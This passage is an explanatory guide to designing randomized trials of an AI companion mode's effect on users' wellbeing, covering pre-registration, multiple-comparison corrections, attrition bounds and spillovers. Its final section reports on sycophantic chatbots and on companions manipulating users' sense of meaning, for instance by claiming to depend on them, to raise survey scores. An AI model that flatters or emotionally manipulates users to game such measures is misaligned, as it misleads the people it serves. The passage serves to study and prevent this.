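Some effects may also take time to appear. When Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people for two weeks, they found no significant change in competence or autonomy at the end of the break. Two weeks later, after people could use AI again, those who had gone without it for longer scored 0.18 SD higher on both. A trial that ended with the break would have missed both results, though the autonomy result only just reached significance after correction for multiple tests and needs replicating.

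A six-month survey delays the launch, because the comparison group has to go without the companion mode until then, and more people will drop out of the study. A company could reasonably launch after four weeks if the early results were good, provided that it withheld the mode from a small random group of users until the six-month survey.

### Committing to the outcomes in advance

The French trial is a good model for stopping researchers from choosing their outcomes after seeing the results. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, registered the trial on 3 January, about three weeks before participants were due to start their conversations. They named their primary outcomes, the ones used mainly to judge the results: life satisfaction, loneliness, and how happy and how depressed people had felt the day before. Satisfaction with relationships, meals eaten alone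 and the pleasantness of the conversations were secondary.

The researchers' detailed plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), also committed them to comparing the two groups' final answers after adjusting for each person's first answer, age, gender, education and a few other characteristics. They promised to document any departure from the plan.

Settling on the calculation in advance matters because reasonable methods can give different results. A World Bank blog post describes a trial in Malawian childcare centres. When the researchers subtracted each centre's starting score from its final score, they found an improvement of 0.45 SD that wasn't significant. When they adjusted for the starting score instead, as the French plan does, the improvement was 0.58 SD and clearly significant. Subtraction works badly for noisy measures because it adds the error in the first score to the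 error in the second. For yesterday's affect, where scores in the two surveys have a correlation of 0.45, subtraction would require 10% more people than ignoring the first survey, while adjustment would require 20% fewer.

A public plan also helps readers notice what a summary leaves out. The French plan lists happiness and depression separately, but Fréget and colleagues mention only depressive affect in the abstract of their results paper. Readers of the plan know to look for the happiness result in the full paper.

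The companion trial should add a question about meaning, ratings made at the time of the conversations and a survey after six months, all of which the French plan lacked.

### Correcting for several outcomes

Testing three outcomes instead of one makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. Holm's method, which Ibrahim and colleagues used, corrects for this by ranking the p-values. With three outcomes, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.017. If it is, the next must be below 0.025 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure. If the companion trial produced p-values of 0.012 for affect, 0.030 for meaning and 0.040 for life satisfaction, only the affect result would count as significant.

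Holm's method is stricter than it needs to be when outcomes are closely related. The French plan uses the Romano–Wolf procedure, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how extreme the results would be by chance, given how the outcomes are correlated. The plan applies the procedure separately to wellbeing, relationships and time spent with others, so adding a question about meals doesn't make the life satisfaction test stricter.

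Correcting for multiple comparisons can change whether a result is significant. Zhao and colleagues' main finding was that giving up AI reduced loneliness (p = 0.028). They did not correct this p-value because they had registered loneliness as a separate hypothesis. If they had grouped loneliness with their other two primary outcomes, emotional state and psychological wellbeing, the result would have failed the first step of Holm's correction.

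Correcting for multiple outcomes makes false claims of benefit less likely, but it also makes real harms harder to establish. A company worried that its product lowers life satisfaction could hide the fall by registering a dozen other outcomes alongside it. It would be safer to apply the correction to claims that the product helps, and to publish the uncorrected estimate and confidence interval for every measure so that readers can check for harm. These results should appear before any index that combines the measures, because an index could hide measures moving in opposite directions.

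### People who drop out, and people who want to please

Suppose 90% of the comparison group finish the trial but only 80% of the companion group do. If the people who left were those the mode had made miserable, the remaining users would look misleadingly content.

The French plan includes a check called Lee bounds. Researchers remove people from the group with fewer dropouts until the completion rates match. They calculate the effect once with the highest scorers removed and once with the lowest scorers removed. The two results show the best and worst cases, assuming the product makes people only more likely to leave or only more likely to stay. Here they would remove about 11% of the comparison group's answers. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves the estimated effect by about 0.21 SD in either direction, so an effect of 0.1 SD could disappear or change sign. With completion rates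 of 80% and 79%, the estimate would move by only about 0.03 SD in either direction.

To keep people answering, the company should therefore pay them for completing surveys, whether or not they still use the mode. It should also count anyone who abandons the mode as part of the companion group, because removing those people would leave only the users who liked it.

Participants may also give the answers they think researchers want. Zhao and colleagues asked their comparison group to give up AI for one day, partly so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same experiment. Comparing two versions of the companion without telling participants which one they have reduces this bias even more.

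Researchers can also check self-reports against behaviour. At the end of the UK trial, Kirk and colleagues let people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. The 44% who did so had also reported much more sadness about the conversations ending (66 out of 100, against 36 for the others), which suggests that the ratings reflected individuals' attachment. But people with friendlier chatbots were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye, even though they reported more sadness, so the behaviour gives weaker support to the difference in ratings between chatbots.

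### Averages that hide harm

Suppose that the companion mode raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for 90% of users and lowers it by a whole point for the other 10%:

(0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × −1) = +0.08 points

The average can improve even if one user in ten is much worse off. Reporting how many people chose each answer, as the OECD suggests, could reveal this, because more people might score 4 or lower.

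Researchers can also look for subgroups that respond differently, if they name them in advance. The French plan lists prior loneliness, age, gender, remote working and whether someone has a partner. These comparisons need far more people. To detect that an effect is 0.1 SD larger in the lonelier half of users than in the rest, the company would need about 6,280 people per group, four times as many as for an average effect of that size. To detect an effect of 0.1 SD within a tenth of users, it would need 15,700 per group.

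A trial that recruits only lonely people might miss harm to everyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether flattery mainly affected people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI, and found no sign that it did.

A trial of this size cannot rule out rare crises. If the mode caused a crisis in one user in 1,000, a companion group of 1,570 would have about a one in five chance of containing no cases. Finding such cases requires incident reports and monitoring after launch.

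### People who never use the product

Someone who spends the evening with an AI companion may stop phoning a friend, whose life may then get worse too. If the friend is in the comparison group, satisfaction falls in both groups and the trial underestimates the harm.

The company could avoid this by assigning whole communities, such as university halls, to have the mode or not. Residents of one hall tend to resemble each other, so each person adds less information. If answers within halls of 50 people correlate at just 0.02, the trial needs about twice as many participants:

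1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 ≈ 2

A cheaper option is to ask each participant to name a friend or partner, and then ask that person how satisfied they are with their own life. This could reveal gains as well as losses. Zhao and colleagues surveyed only their participants, so nobody knows whether the relatives and coworkers who helped them in place of an AI enjoyed being asked or found it a nuisance.

### When the measure becomes a target

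A measure can be accurate in a trial and become misleading once a company trains its models to raise it.

The best evidence concerns short-term ratings. In the UK trial, friendly models lost most of their early advantage in engagement within a month, so a developer who trained on first impressions would make models friendlier than people want in the long run. When Kirk and colleagues tested the models on standard questions, sycophancy scores also rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest.

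Asking better questions about each session might not help. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated conversations with the flattering chatbot as more helpful and reported feeling better after them. A company that optimised for either answer would have chosen the version that lowered social satisfaction.

In-session affect is easy to manipulate because the company controls what happens just before the question and gets the answer within seconds. A sense of meaning is probably the next easiest of the three main measures to manipulate. An AI companion can tell users that it depends on them, or that their struggles are part of a great story. This may change their answers without changing anything else in their lives.

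Life satisfaction is harder to manipulate because it depends on work, health, money and relationships, which a chatbot can't easily influence. Answers also arrive too slowly and vary too much to guide daily training. But a well-timed gratitude exercise could still raise reported life satisfaction.

Affect over the whole day is probably the hardest measure to game, provided that an independent organization sends the prompts at random times. To raise the average, the product has to make people feel better throughout the day, mostly while they aren't using it. An AI companion that kept people pleasantly amused all day would score well. Someone who values meaning might object to relying on affect alone, but the score would still be accurate, because those users really would feel better.

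Whichever measure a company trains on, it should judge the product by measures it did not use in training, and test the winning version on new people. If it tries 20 versions of the companion mode with 1,570 users each, and none has any effect, the best will still appear to raise wellbeing by about 0.05 SD by chance.
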